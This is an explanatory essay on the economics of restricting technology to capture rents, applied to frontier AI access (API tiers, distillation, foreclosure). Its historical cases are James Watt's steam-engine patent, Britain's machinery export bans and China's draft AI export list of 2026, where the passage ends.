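# Incentives to restrict access to advanced AI and capture rents

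## When restricting a technology pays

Anyone who controls a productive technology, whether an inventor with a patent, a company with a secret process or a government that guards its borders, has to decide who else may use it. Economists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology to new users, firms or countries. The public gains from diffusion because more people get the product and usually pay less for it, but the holder's income can be highest when diffusion is slow or partial. Governments and courts have at times overruled the holder through a compulsory licence (a legal order or permission that lets others use a patent without the holder's free consent) or a consent decree (a court-approved settlement in which a company accepts obligations to end a case).

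The conflict arose over steam engines in eighteenth-century Britain and later over shoe machinery, telephone patents, aluminium and HIV medicines. It now arises over frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, which a developer can sell to everyone, offer to a chosen few or keep for itself. One small example largely explains when a holder earns more by limiting a technology than by spreading it.

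### One seller, one price

Suppose a technology lets a firm make a product for 10 a unit. Each buyer wants one unit, but buyers differ in what they would pay, and the price P and the number sold Q obey P = 100 − Q. If any firm could use the technology, competition would drive the price down to 10 and buyers would take 90 units. Sellers would earn nothing above their costs. Each buyer would gain the difference between what they would have paid and 10, for a total of 4,050 (half of 90 × 90).

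If only one firm has the technology, each extra unit it sells lowers the price of all the others, so it sells far fewer than 90. Its profit is (P − 10) × Q, or (90 − Q) × Q, which peaks at Q = 45. The firm charges 55 and earns 45 × 45 = 2,025. Buyers keep a gain of 1,012.5. The other 1,012.5 of the original 4,050 is lost, because 45 people who would have paid more than the product costs to make go without it.

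Rent is income from controlling something scarce, above what it took to bring that thing into use. If the firm spent 1,500 on developing the technology, then 525 of its 2,025 profit is rent and the rest covers the development cost. In practice the split is rarely this clear, because one success usually has to cover the cost of several failures. A high margin alone, such as Nvidia's on its AI chips, is therefore weak evidence of how large the rent is.

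A firm with market power doesn't have to exclude anyone. If it charges every buyer exactly what that buyer would pay, an extra sale no longer lowers the price of the others, so the firm sells all 90 units and earns 4,050. This is perfect price discrimination, where price discrimination means charging buyers different prices for the same thing based on what they will pay. Everyone who values the product above its cost gets it, but the seller keeps the whole gain. Real sellers can only approximate this, with one price for each country or type of customer, and only if they can tell buyers apart and stop those who pay little from reselling to those who pay a lot.

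AI developers are well placed to do this when they sell through an API, an interface through which customers use a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. The developer can meter each customer, offer discounts and cut off a reseller. It can also run a restricted tier, which reserves a model or capability for approved customers while others get a weaker or safeguarded version. A developer that releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters others can download and run, gives up most of that control but not all of the income. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Chinese company Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and still charges customers for hosting them.

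### Keep it or license it

Suppose an equally efficient rival asks the technology's sole holder for a licence. If both sell, each choosing its output given the other's, each makes 30 units, the price falls to 40 and each earns 900. The rival would pay at most the 900 it expects to earn, which would leave the holder with at most 1,800. The holder earns 2,025 by refusing, so no flat fee makes licensing worthwhile.

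A royalty on each unit earns the holder more, up to a point. At a royalty of 45, the rival's cost per unit rises to 55, so it can't sell at a profit and the holder again earns 2,025. Any lower royalty lets the rival in and leaves the two firms with less in total. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) analyses the related case of an inventor who makes nothing and licenses a whole competitive industry. With the numbers here, the industry sells 45 units at 55 each and pays the inventor 45 a unit, or 2,025 in total. Every manufacturer has the technology, but buyers pay the same price and get the same quantity as if one firm had kept it. The number of licensees is therefore a poor measure of diffusion unless one also looks at price and quantity.

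Licensing earns the holder more than restricting access when the licensee can reach buyers whom the holder cannot. If there were also a foreign market with the same demand, closed to the holder, a licensee there could earn another 2,025 and pay most of it to the holder, whose home sales would not suffer. *The Licensing Dilemma* (Fosfuri, 2006) describes a similar case among makers of acrylic acid, an ingredient of paints and adhesives. These firms had come to license mostly for fast-growing markets they could not otherwise reach.

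### Five conditions that favour restriction

The first condition is that the holder has few rivals. *Licensing the Market for Technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 1999) examines the case where several firms each hold their own version of a technology. If each firm earns π(N) when N firms sell the product, a holder that sells one licence and collects all of the licensee's profit as its fee changes its income by 2π(N+1) − π(N). For a lone holder that is 1,800 − 2,025, a loss of 225. If there are two holders earning 900 each and one sells a licence, three firms earn 506.25 each and the licensor collects 1,012.5. It gains 112.5 because the other holder bears part of the loss from added competition. The other holder has the same incentive to license. Once both have sold a licence, four firms earn 324 each and each holder ends with 648, less than the 900 it earned before. Arora and Fosfuri point out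 that holders in this position have a motive to agree to stop licensing.

Fosfuri looked for the pattern in the licensing records of large chemical firms, covering 107 products between 1986 and 1996. Firms licensed less where they had a larger share of the product market. As the number of firms able to supply the technology increased, licensing first rose and then fell. (In the example, the gain from one licence also rises and then falls, from 112.5 with two holders to 141.75 with three and 126 with four.) These are correlations from one industry with an unusually long tradition of licensing, but one of the study's case histories illustrates the mechanism. Union Carbide, the largest producer of ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze, did not license its process. Scientific Design, an engineering firm that sold no ethylene glycol and so had no sales to protect, licensed a competing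 process to any firm that wanted it. Union Carbide later began to license too, but selectively.

A firm has less reason to license its technology the further ahead it is, because a rival with a much worse technology offers little competition. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, studied two competing firms that can license for a flat fee, and found that major innovations stay unlicensed while equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones. The running example shows why. If the rival already has a method that costs 25 a unit, the holder earns 1,225 and the rival 400. A licence would bring both to 900, so the holder would lose 325 and the rival would gain 500, and any fee in between would suit both. If the rival's method costs 52, the holder earns 1,936 and the rival only 4. With a licence, the holder would then lose 1,036 and the rival would gain only 896, so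 no fee would suit both.

The second condition is fear of leakage, in which the technology reaches excluded users through resale, copying, emigration or imitation. Arrow observed that knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to reproduce, so that, without legal protection, "any one purchaser can destroy the monopoly". The holder can avoid this risk by using the knowledge only in its own business, but Arrow added that this may earn little if others could use it better. Fosfuri describes how the American company RCA licensed its colour television technology to Japanese firms for use in Japan and then had to compete with them in the United States. In the example, a foreign licensee that enters the home market cuts the holder's profit there from 2,025 to 900, so the licence is worth selling only if the fee exceeds 1,125 multiplied by the chance of entry.

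Restrictions on AI typically leak through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, model a rival that buys the leader's outputs at the list price and uses them to train a cheaper, somewhat weaker model. This can help users while hurting the leader. In one example with illustrative numbers, the leader's share of buyers falls from 40 per cent to 10, but the rival serves 60 per cent, so the share with no model falls from 60 per cent to 30. The leader can respond without withholding its model, by distilling a small, cheap version itself. If launching that version costs little enough, it takes the rival's customers and also reaches people who could not afford the original. Sen and colleagues assume that the leader's best model is already on sale, so their results do not cover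 a leader that delays the release.

Third, the holder may compete with its own customers. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier denies or worsens an input that its rivals in another market need. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2007) treats it as a way of using power in one market to restrict output in another. Economists of the Chicago school long doubted that foreclosure pays, because if the supplier can already collect the full 2,025 through the price of the input, as with the royalty of 45, it gains nothing more by shutting the rival out, and it loses if the rival's product is better. Foreclosure makes sense only where something keeps the supplier from charging that much.

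Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, applies this to an AI company that sells API access to firms whose applications compete with its own. The company can give these firms slower responses, shorter input limits or fewer features, and it weighs the users its own application would win against the API fees it would lose as rivals leave. In the model, the gap in service widens with the company's profit margin on its own application and narrows when the API price is high or rivals can easily move elsewhere. These directions are more trustworthy than Besanson's numbers for particular companies, many of which rest on judgement. The model also has a single supplier, whereas real customers can often switch.

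The fourth condition is scarce capacity, which reduces the profit a firm loses by refusing a customer. Normally the firm loses the profit on the sale. But if it can make only 30 units and 45 customers want one at its published price of 55, it can refuse any 15 of them, including a competitor, and still sell everything. Each unit it supplies to a rival is also one it cannot use itself. In AI, the scarce item is often compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models.

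The last condition follows from the difference between earning 2,025 with a single price and 4,050 with separate prices. A holder that must charge everyone the same price can serve people who would pay 30 only by cutting the price for those who would pay 90, so it excludes the first group. Resale and copying can prevent separate pricing. A drug sold cheaply in a poor country may be resold in a rich one, and if a university gets model weights for free and someone posts them online, a bank can use them for free too.

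### What pulls the other way

The holder's need for revenue weighs against restricting access. A firm that keeps a technology to itself earns only what its own products bring in, and a developer with large bills may be unable to wait for that revenue. Besanson estimates that in early 2026 about 80 per cent of the revenue of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came from business customers and the API. In Besanson's model, that share is large enough to remove nearly all the gain from worsening the API to protect Anthropic's consumer chatbot.

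High prices also attract competitors. At a price of 55, any newcomer who can make the product for less has a reason to enter, so a holder who expects competition may want customers to get used to its product first. Xu and colleagues model a developer that expects a competitor next period and sells to a business that gets better at using a model the longer it works with it. If that learning is weak, the developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If learning is moderate, it opens the model less, so that the rival's model is harder to adopt. If learning is strong, it cuts the fee and opens the model more than in the moderate case, though not fully, and relies on the customer's experience with it to keep them. Companies have moved both toward and away from openness. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but in 2026 offered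 its new Muse Spark only through its own applications and an API. OpenAI kept its main models closed and added open-weight ones alongside them.

Holders usually defend restriction by arguing that rents pay for invention. If everyone could copy the technology at once, the price would fall to 10, the inventor would never recover the 1,500, and a sensible inventor would not start. Buyers would lose the whole 4,050. A technology that cost 3,000 to develop would be worth having, but a seller charging a single price could earn only 2,025 from it and would not recover the cost. Arrow accepted the argument but pointed out that the reward from property rights, "precisely to the extent that it is successful", leaves the invention underused. He preferred that governments and other non-profit bodies finance more of the research.

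The defence is weaker for a holder who is already secure. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of a unit from 40 to 10. An outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry can charge a royalty of 30, leave the price at 40, and earn 1,800 on 60 units. A protected monopolist would see its profit rise from 900 to 2,025. The invention is worth only 1,125 to the monopolist because the new profits partly replace the old ones. Arrow showed that any cost-cutting invention is worth more to the outside inventor than to the monopolist. The ranking can reverse for new products. In the model in *Product Innovation Incentives*, a later reply to Arrow, a monopolist gains more than a firm facing one competitor if the new product is of higher quality than the old. Arrow also counted a temporary lead, open to challenge by the next inventor, as closer to competition than to monopoly. The invention argument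 is therefore strongest for a recent lead that others can still overtake.

### Three reasons for the same refusal

A holder may restrict a technology for reasons unrelated to rent, and an observer can't identify the reason from price and quantity alone. The monopolist in the example sells 45 units at 55. A fully competitive industry whose factories could make only 45 units would also sell them at 55. If each unit instead did 45 worth of harm to bystanders, that would raise its true cost to 55, and a regulator who cared only about the public good would choose the same price and quantity.

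A shortage of computing capacity is the easier innocent explanation to check. Worse service for API customers may be a sign of foreclosure, or a large training run may be using the machines. Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a company's own application and its API at the same time of day for months, since a temporary shortage should not produce a lasting gap between the two.

Restrictions justified by safety are harder to judge, because a restricted tier can prevent real harm and enrich the holder at once. Besanson, writing after Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, suggests three conditions for presuming that such a tier is legitimate. The company should publish its reasons in advance, admit everyone with a comparable need (competitors included) and set out the technical conditions for wider release. A company could meet all three and still welcome the exclusivity,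 so how access changes over time is a better test of motive. A holder who is short of capacity should serve more buyers once a new data centre opens, and a holder worried about misuse should widen access once its safeguards work or others sell the same capability. If access stays narrow after that, rent becomes the likelier explanation.

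## James Watt's steam-engine patent

James Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton wanted as many customers as possible for their steam engine and no rival builders, and for about 25 years they largely got both.

Before Watt, British mines were pumped by engines of a design that Thomas Newcomen introduced in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the pressure of the air outside pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The water also cooled the cylinder, so every stroke burned coal to reheat it. Watt added a separate condenser, a second vessel where the steam could condense while the cylinder stayed hot. The fuel saving hardly mattered at coal mines, where fuel was cheap, but it mattered a great deal at the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in the far south-west of England, which had to bring in their coal by sea from Wales.

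Watt patented the condenser in 1769. Patents normally lasted fourteen years, so his would have expired in 1783, and he had no successful engine at work until 1775. That year Parliament extended the patent to 1800. Watt had argued that the engine needed long and costly refinement after he took out the patent, as Nuvolari recounts in *Collective Inventions*.

Boulton had planned from the start to sell widely. Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann (2011), in *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800*, quote a 1769 letter in which he turned down a licence for three counties because "I find it very well worth to make for all the world". In the same letter he gave a reason unrelated to rent for keeping other builders out, which was that ignorant engineers would do bad work and ruin the engine's reputation.

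### One third of the coal saved

The firm supplied the mines with drawings and a few important parts at cost and supervised construction, while each mine bought everything else and put up the engine house. As Nuvolari (2001) explains in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, its profit came from an annual premium equal to one third of what the mine saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work.

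This was a form of price discrimination, since mines that burned a lot of expensive coal saved more with the new engine and so paid more. Each mine kept two thirds of its saving, so the premium alone never made the new engine a worse buy than the old one. Boulton and Watt also had almost no mining business to protect, apart from shares in a few mines, so they didn't face the loss that made refusing to license the better choice in the keep-or-license example.

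The Cornish mine Poldice shows how large the premium could be. In October 1778, Boulton, Watt and four others certified that two old engines there had burned 14,080 bushels of coal in 61 days. The certificate, reprinted in Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844), set the standard for the firm's charges in Cornwall. It implies a "duty", Watt's own measure of efficiency, of about 7.04 million pounds of water raised one foot for each bushel of coal.

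In 1793 seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall averaged a duty of 19.57 million. An engine of that quality would have done the Poldice work with about 5,060 bushels of coal (14,080 × 7.04 ÷ 19.57), saving about 9,020. *Engine Dues*, a reconstruction of how the firm calculated its premiums, puts a bushel at 84 pounds and coal at roughly £1 a ton. On those figures the mine would have saved about 338 tons, worth £338, and owed the firm £113 for the 61 days, or about £675 for a full year at the same rate. The coal price is a rough one from 1760, and with Pole's 94-pound bushel the annual charge rises to about £755.

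The comparison with an old engine favoured the firm. The engineer John Smeaton had already improved the Newcomen engine so that it did 40 or 50 per cent more work per bushel of coal, but the Poldice standard did not account for this. If the mine's real alternative was a Smeaton engine, the premium was 60 to 70 per cent of the true saving. Watt admitted in a letter to Smeaton that "our own interest makes us except your improved engines". Pole defends the firm on the grounds that the mines had agreed to the standard.

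The mine owners came to resent the premiums. These were highest in winter, when the pumps worked hardest and the mines produced least, and owners learned the amount only when it fell due. The firm switched to simpler formulas and eventually to fixed annual sums, but owners disputed those too, especially after large-scale mining in Anglesey pushed down copper prices in the 1780s. Pole reports that the firm was said to have received nearly £180,000 from Cornwall for coal savings alone. That is about £3,700 for each of the 49 pumping engines Nuvolari counts there.

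### Keeping other builders out

Watt claimed that his patent covered more than the condenser. In a notice in the Bristol newspapers during the later lawsuits, he listed six features as covered, including a cylinder with a closed top, a piston driven by steam instead of air, and even the use of oil or grease to seal the piston. Nuvolari points out that an engineer could hardly move away from Newcomen's design without using at least one of these features.

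Jonathan Hornblower, a Cornish engineer, patented an engine in 1781 that passed steam through two cylinders in turn, a design now called a compound engine. It performed poorly at first. Hornblower found that a separate condenser greatly improved it, but fitting one risked infringing Watt's patent. In 1791 he began installing engines in Cornish mines and asked Parliament to extend his patent, using the same argument that had worked for Watt in 1775. Boulton and Watt opposed the request, calling the engine a copy, and Parliament turned it down.

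The firm never took Jonathan Hornblower to court. It first sued clearer targets, including Edward Bull, who built simplified Watt engines for Cornish mines, and the partnership of Maberly and Jabez Hornblower, Jonathan's brother, which built engines in London. Bull argued that Watt's patent was invalid because it didn't describe the invention properly. The courts upheld the patent in 1799, a year before it ran out. The firm then sent injunctions to every other user of an unlicensed engine it could find, including the owners of Jonathan Hornblower's engines, and all of them settled. A record at The National Archives shows that Richard Trevithick, later the leading builder of high-pressure engines, agreed to pay the premium on an unlicensed engine at Ding Dong Mine.

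Historians disagree about how tightly Boulton and Watt restricted access to their engine. Nuvolari (2001) writes that they refused to license Cornish engineers who wanted to improve it. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, concludes from new archival material that they were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license. Both may be right, but about different people. The settlements of 1799 let mines keep engines they already had, which is very different from letting a competitor build new ones.

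There is much less evidence that the firm actively resisted high-pressure steam. Watt engines worked at little more than atmospheric pressure, and adding a second cylinder improves an engine only at higher pressures. Hornblower discussed using high-pressure steam around 1785 but did not build the engine. After inspecting what was probably the best engine in Cornwall, Watt reportedly called it perfect and said that no further improvement could be expected. This remark is evidence of his view of the technology, but it was not a legal threat.

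### How many engines were built

The best evidence on diffusion is a list of British steam engines that Kanefsky and Robey published in 1980 and Kanefsky later updated. From it, Nuvolari and colleagues count 97 engines of the Newcomen type built between 1700 and 1733, 442 between 1734 and 1774, and 616 between 1775 and 1800. Boulton and Watt built 479 in that last period, or 449 by the count of Jennifer Tann, a historian who worked through the firm's papers. The list contains 2,279 engines, so these four counts leave out several hundred. It also misses some small engines, which left few records, and counts some engines twice because their owners moved them.

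Steam-engine construction sped up while Watt's patent was in force. Builders put up about 11 Newcomen engines a year between 1734 and 1774, and about 42 Newcomen and Watt engines a year after that. More than half of the later engines were still Newcomen engines.

Coal prices mostly explain why many mines and mills did without Watt's engine. Over the eighteenth century, Northumberland, on the northern coalfield, got 163 Newcomen engines and only 20 of Watt's, while London, where coal was expensive, got 44 and 77. Nuvolari and colleagues compared otherwise similar counties and found that those with expensive coal built about six fewer Newcomen engines between 1775 and 1800, but the shortfall in Watt engines was less than four. The mines and mills without Watt's engine were therefore largely those that would have saved the least by using it. Other engineers were the people the patent shut out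 most completely.

### Lean's Engine Reporter

When the patent expired in 1800, Cornish mines stopped ordering from Boulton and Watt, and the firm called its engineer in the county back to Birmingham. Expiry immediately ended the premiums the mines had been paying, without a court having to set terms as it would for a compulsory licence. But expiry did not improve the engines. The owners were content with the savings and neglected maintenance for about a decade.

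In 1811 a group of mine managers set out to change this by appointing one of their number, Joel Lean, to publish a monthly report on the county's pumping engines, with the technical details and duty of each one. Lean's Engine Reporter, which ran until 1904, let everyone see which designs worked best and led the engineers to compete with one another. In 1812 Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine at the Wheal Prosper mine and left others free to copy it, and its layout became the standard Cornish one. It kept Watt's condenser but used steam at higher pressure, cutting off the supply early in the stroke so that the steam already in the cylinder did the rest of the work by expanding.

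The figures below, in millions, come from Pole, whom Nuvolari quotes for the later years.

| Engines | Average duty | Best engine |
|---|---|---|
| Old engines at Poldice, 1778 | 7.0 | not given |
| Watt engines in Cornwall, 1793 | 19.6 | not given |
| Watt engines in Cornwall, 1798 | 15.8 | 27.5 |
| Cornish engines, 1821 | 28 | 47 |
| Cornish engines, by 1844 | above 50 | above 100 |

Some of this rise may reflect inflated figures, because an engineer's reputation depended on the published number. Sceptics elsewhere in Britain called the Cornish results gross exaggerations. The Reporter also started at almost the same time as high-pressure pumping, so it is hard to say how much publication added by itself. The cylinder sizes engineers chose suggest that it helped. The Leans' tables showed that duty rose with the width of the cylinder up to about 80 inches and then fell, and engineers settled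 on roughly that size, which they could not have worked out from any theory of the time.

Investors in Cornish mines benefited from sharing because they usually owned stakes in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Engineers benefited too, because mines hired them one job at a time and a good result in the Reporter advertised their work. Memories of Boulton and Watt also encouraged sharing. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, calculates that Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.38 per cent in 1698–1812 to 0.89 per cent in 1813–1852, while its engineers were leading the field. In 1812 Arthur Woolf, a Cornish engineer, tried to charge for a patented compound engine as Boulton and Watt had, by taking a share of the savings on fuel, but most mines waited until the patent expired in 1818.

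### Did the patent hold back steam power?

The economists Boldrin and Levine, in *Against Intellectual Monopoly*, use Watt's patent as their leading example of a harmful patent. They argue that it delayed the industrial revolution by a decade or two, and that the key invention it blocked was the high-pressure engine. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, accept that high-pressure steam developed only after 1800 but blame other causes, above all a widespread belief that it was too dangerous. They suggest that the patent actually hastened the development of high-pressure steam by giving Trevithick a reason to find a design that avoided the condenser.

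Boldrin and Levine claim, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Steam Engine Time Delay*, that few steam engines were built under Watt's monopoly. In fact, builders put up at least 1,095 engines in those 26 years, against 539 of the Newcomen type in the previous 75. Boldrin and Levine make a better point when they note that Britain added about 750 horsepower a year during the patent and more than 4,000 a year in the thirty years after it expired. The list of engines stops in 1800, so it can't test that comparison, and faster growth after a patent expires is weak evidence by itself because construction had already been speeding up. The evidence on the earlier Newcomen patent has the same problem. Construction rose from about 4 engines a year to 11 after it expired in 1733, and historians have blamed royalties of up to £350 a year for the slow start, but by then many more people also knew how to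 build an engine.

The duty figures also support Boldrin and Levine's claim that fuel efficiency changed little during the patent, which seems right apart from the large jump that Watt's own engine brought. Smeaton measured a duty of about 18 million on two Watt engines around 1778, and the Cornish averages of the 1790s were no better. Boldrin and Levine's claim of a fivefold improvement between 1810 and 1835 looks too high. The average a little more than tripled between 1798 and 1844, so a fivefold rise would require the engines to have deteriorated badly in the slack years after 1800.

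Either the patent's blocking of better designs or engineers' fear of high pressure could explain why efficiency stalled. Evidence from outside Cornwall favours Selgin and Turner. Manufacturers in Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, were free of Watt's patent from 1800 and could read about the Cornish results, but most kept low-pressure engines until at least the late 1840s. William Fairbairn, an engineer who spent years trying to convert them, blamed "the fears and prejudices of the manufacturers". Trevithick's first high-pressure engines were also cheap and compact but burned about 25 per cent more coal than Watt's, according to Nuvolari's *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*, so they had little to offer a Cornish mine until someone combined high pressure with the condenser.

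Hornblower's case is the best evidence that the patent slowed progress. If Parliament had refused the extension in 1775, the condenser would have been free to use from 1783, two years before Hornblower was discussing high-pressure steam for an engine that needed a condenser. But the engine counts and duty figures can't show whether the mines would have trusted such an engine in the 1780s, or whether Boulton would have paid to develop Watt's engine with only eight years of protection left. Bottomley regards the condenser as a near-ideal example of a patent attracting that kind of investment.

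## Britain's bans on exporting machinery and skilled workers

A British patent like Watt's had no force in France or America, so Parliament tried to keep new techniques at home by making it a crime to ship certain machines abroad or to persuade a skilled worker to emigrate. These bans lasted for more than a century. The state neither owned the machines nor employed the workers, so it had to restrain people who often stood to gain by selling or leaving.

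### What Parliament banned

Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 that restricted the export of machinery or skilled workers, in trades from textiles to clockmaking and mining. The main textile laws are listed below, followed by the repeals.

| Year | Change in the law |
|---|---|
| 1695 | Ban on exporting knitting frames |
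| 1719 | Penalties for recruiting artisans to work abroad, and for artisans who refuse to return |
| 1749 | Heavier penalties for recruiters, now in every trade; ban on exporting wool and silk tools |
| 1774 | Ban on exporting cotton and linen tools |
| 1781 | Wider ban on textile machines, including models and plans |
| 1782 | Similar rules for cloth printing |
| 1824 | Freedom for artisans to emigrate |
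| 1825 | New customs law that keeps machinery exports under control |
| 1843 | End of the controls on machinery |

Under the 1719 act, anyone who recruited an artisan to work abroad could be fined up to £100 and jailed for three months. The 1749 act raised the penalty to £500 and a year in prison for each worker. An artisan who ignored an official warning to come home within six months lost his property, his right to inherit and his status as a British subject. Adam Smith described these penalties in *The Wealth of Nations* and thought them contrary to "the boasted liberty of the subject".

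Anyone caught shipping wool or silk tools lost them and owed £200, according to a notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper. A captain who knowingly took them on board owed £100, and the customs officer who seized them kept half the proceeds.

### Cotton manufacturers against machine makers

Cotton manufacturers wanted the bans because they feared foreign competitors with British machines. In 1826 a deputation from Manchester was still arguing against unlimited exports, according to its notes, the Manchester Chamber of Commerce's *Heads of Arguments*. Machine makers wanted to sell abroad. The mathematician Charles Babbage took their side in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter of his 1832 book on manufacturing, and argued that the ban sacrificed their interests.

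The machine makers, like Scientific Design in the antifreeze business, didn't sell the final product, so a new mill in Rouen was another customer for them. For the cotton manufacturers, the export ban worked like foreclosure, and they didn't have to buy the machine makers.

It is less clear how much rent the manufacturers earned this way. Many British mills competed with one another, so the ban could not give them the single seller's price of 55 in the earlier example. Foreigners could buy British yarn and cloth cheaply, but the law was meant to stop them from building their own industry. The manufacturers' gain was probably larger export sales, plus somewhat cheaper machines and labour, since machine makers and artisans could legally sell only at home. Artisans gave up higher wages abroad, but Jeremy notes that they also resisted teaching foreigners because it would eventually lower their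 pay.

The machine makers' best argument was that the export ban created the competition it was supposed to prevent. In a Commons debate of May 1826 (Hansard, *Exportation of Machinery*), an MP said that England could supply the whole world with machines, but that its best machine builders were emigrating to make them elsewhere. This had already happened in Belgium, where William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began building wool-spinning machines around 1799. His son John turned the business into one of the largest engineering firms in Europe. The 1824 repeal of the ban on skilled workers emigrating made the problem worse, because the ban on exporting machines remained.

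### How machines and people got out

David Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977), the main study of enforcement, draws on the records of the Board of Trade, the government department that coordinated it. Jeremy concluded that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog summary of the study, smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery.

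Because smugglers could buy insurance, the ban worked much like a tax. If customs caught one shipment in five, for example, an insurer could cover the loss for a little over a fifth of the machine's value, and a foreign mill that wanted the machine badly enough would pay. Nobody counted how many machines got through. Hansard for June 1825 records a speaker in the Commons saying that, thanks to smuggling, "machinery of all kinds was very extensively exported". The speaker was unsympathetic to the ban, but smugglers could not have bought insurance if most shipments had failed.

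After 1825 the Board of Trade could license exports of machines that were still under export controls. This gave machine makers a legal way to export them, but officials had to decide, machine by machine, what a foreign competitor could safely have.

Stopping skilled workers from leaving was even harder. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool for America in May 1774, and Jeremy found his name in the government's register of emigrants. By the following spring, Hague had built the first known spinning jenny in Philadelphia. French manufacturers sent agents to England to recruit workers. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that these agents probably approached workers at meal times or when the factories closed. Some recruits later returned to England to obtain newer machines and hire more workers for their French employers.

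Britain had few people abroad who could identify violators of the bans. One was Phineas Bond, the consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them.

Samuel Slater is the best-known emigrant. He had served an apprenticeship in Derbyshire with Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered spinning frame was the basis of the new cotton mills. Slater decided to emigrate after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a reward to a builder of textile machines. He left in 1789 without drawings and went to Rhode Island, where the merchant Moses Brown had machines that did not work properly. By the end of 1790 Slater had built frames on Arkwright's pattern and got them running.

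Pennsylvania passed its own two-year law in 1788 to keep machinery from leaving. It exempted the wire-toothed cards that workers used to comb wool and cotton, because Philadelphia exported so many of them. Britain had made a similar exception for cards in 1775 to reduce unemployment.

### Did the bans slow other countries down?

The two main spinning machines of the 1770s reached America at very different speeds. James Hargreaves patented the jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once, in 1770. Hague had built his in Philadelphia within five years, and in April 1775 a magazine there printed an illustration and description of another. Arkwright patented the water frame in 1769, but it didn't work well in America until 21 years later. The same export law covered both machines from 1774, so it can't explain the difference. The War of Independence hindered the water frame's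 transfer, but skill probably mattered more. A good carpenter could make a jenny, while a water frame needed accurately made rollers and a mill that could prepare the cotton properly for them.

William Pollard applied for an American patent on a water frame in 1790. His design included two British improvements made after Arkwright's original, so his information was fairly recent. But he appears to have got the central part wrong, using only two pairs of the rollers that draw out the cotton where Arkwright used four, which would have seriously limited the machine.

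Having a machine was not always enough either. In 1783 someone shipped a spinning mule, a newer machine that made finer yarn, from England to Philadelphia, but Joseph Hague could not put it together. (Jeremy isn't certain whether he was the same man as the John Hague who received Pennsylvania's premium.) Philadelphia had the machine and a society to promote manufactures, but Slater took his skills to Rhode Island. This suggests that emigration was a more important channel than machinery exports in the 1780s, although the ban on it failed to close it.

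By the 1820s this was changing. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, had obtained the design of the power loom on a visit to Britain in 1810–1811, and American mechanics built a working version. Witnesses before the parliamentary committees of 1824 and 1825 disagreed about how far the change had gone. The London engineer Henry Maudslay thought the French could copy the latest machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow said that a copyist needed a full-size machine, not just a scale model. The engineer William Fairbairn said that the French had the machines but "have failed in setting them to work". Jeremy suggests that Maudslay was judging by his own workshop, which had precision metal-cutting tools that few others could match.

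If Maudslay was even partly right, the ban on exporting plans was nearly useless. A notice in The Gazette from about 1822 still threatened penalties for exporting models and plans of textile machines. By then, Rees's *Cyclopaedia*, newly published in London in 45 volumes, included long articles on cotton and wool manufacture, and a Philadelphia publisher had been reprinting it for years.

Mill owners' own secrecy makes it even harder to tell what the laws achieved. Owners put up high walls and gatehouses and turned strangers away, and would have done so without the laws. One Norfolk manufacturer did let foreigners in, believing that a really complicated machine would discourage them from copying it.

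Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, test a different explanation, that countries needed technical knowledge written in their own language to adopt the methods of the industrial revolution. They study the late nineteenth century, long after the bans had ended. In countries and colonies that had such writing, comparative advantage shifted toward industries that could benefit a lot from it and away from those that could not. This shift did not happen elsewhere.

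Japan is the paper's main test, because its government produced a huge volume of technical literature in Japanese within a few decades of 1868. The shift appeared there only afterwards. An earlier version of the paper dates the turning point to when Japan had as much written technical knowledge as Germany had in 1870. A government that pays for translation may also be building railways and schools, but those would have to favour the same industries at the same time to produce this pattern.

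The result implies that most of the world would have been slow to adopt British methods even without the bans. It is less informative about the countries Britain was worried about, because Americans could already read English and the French were close enough to recruit British workers in person. For them the bans probably added some cost and a few years' delay on the most complicated machines.

### China's draft list of October 2026

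China is now trying something similar but much narrower with AI. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export bans and restrictions. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Companies had until 15 November to comment, but the ministries required them to register exports of the listed technologies immediately. Registration applies when a company sells a technology to a foreign party or licenses it for use abroad, or when the technology's owner comes under foreign control.

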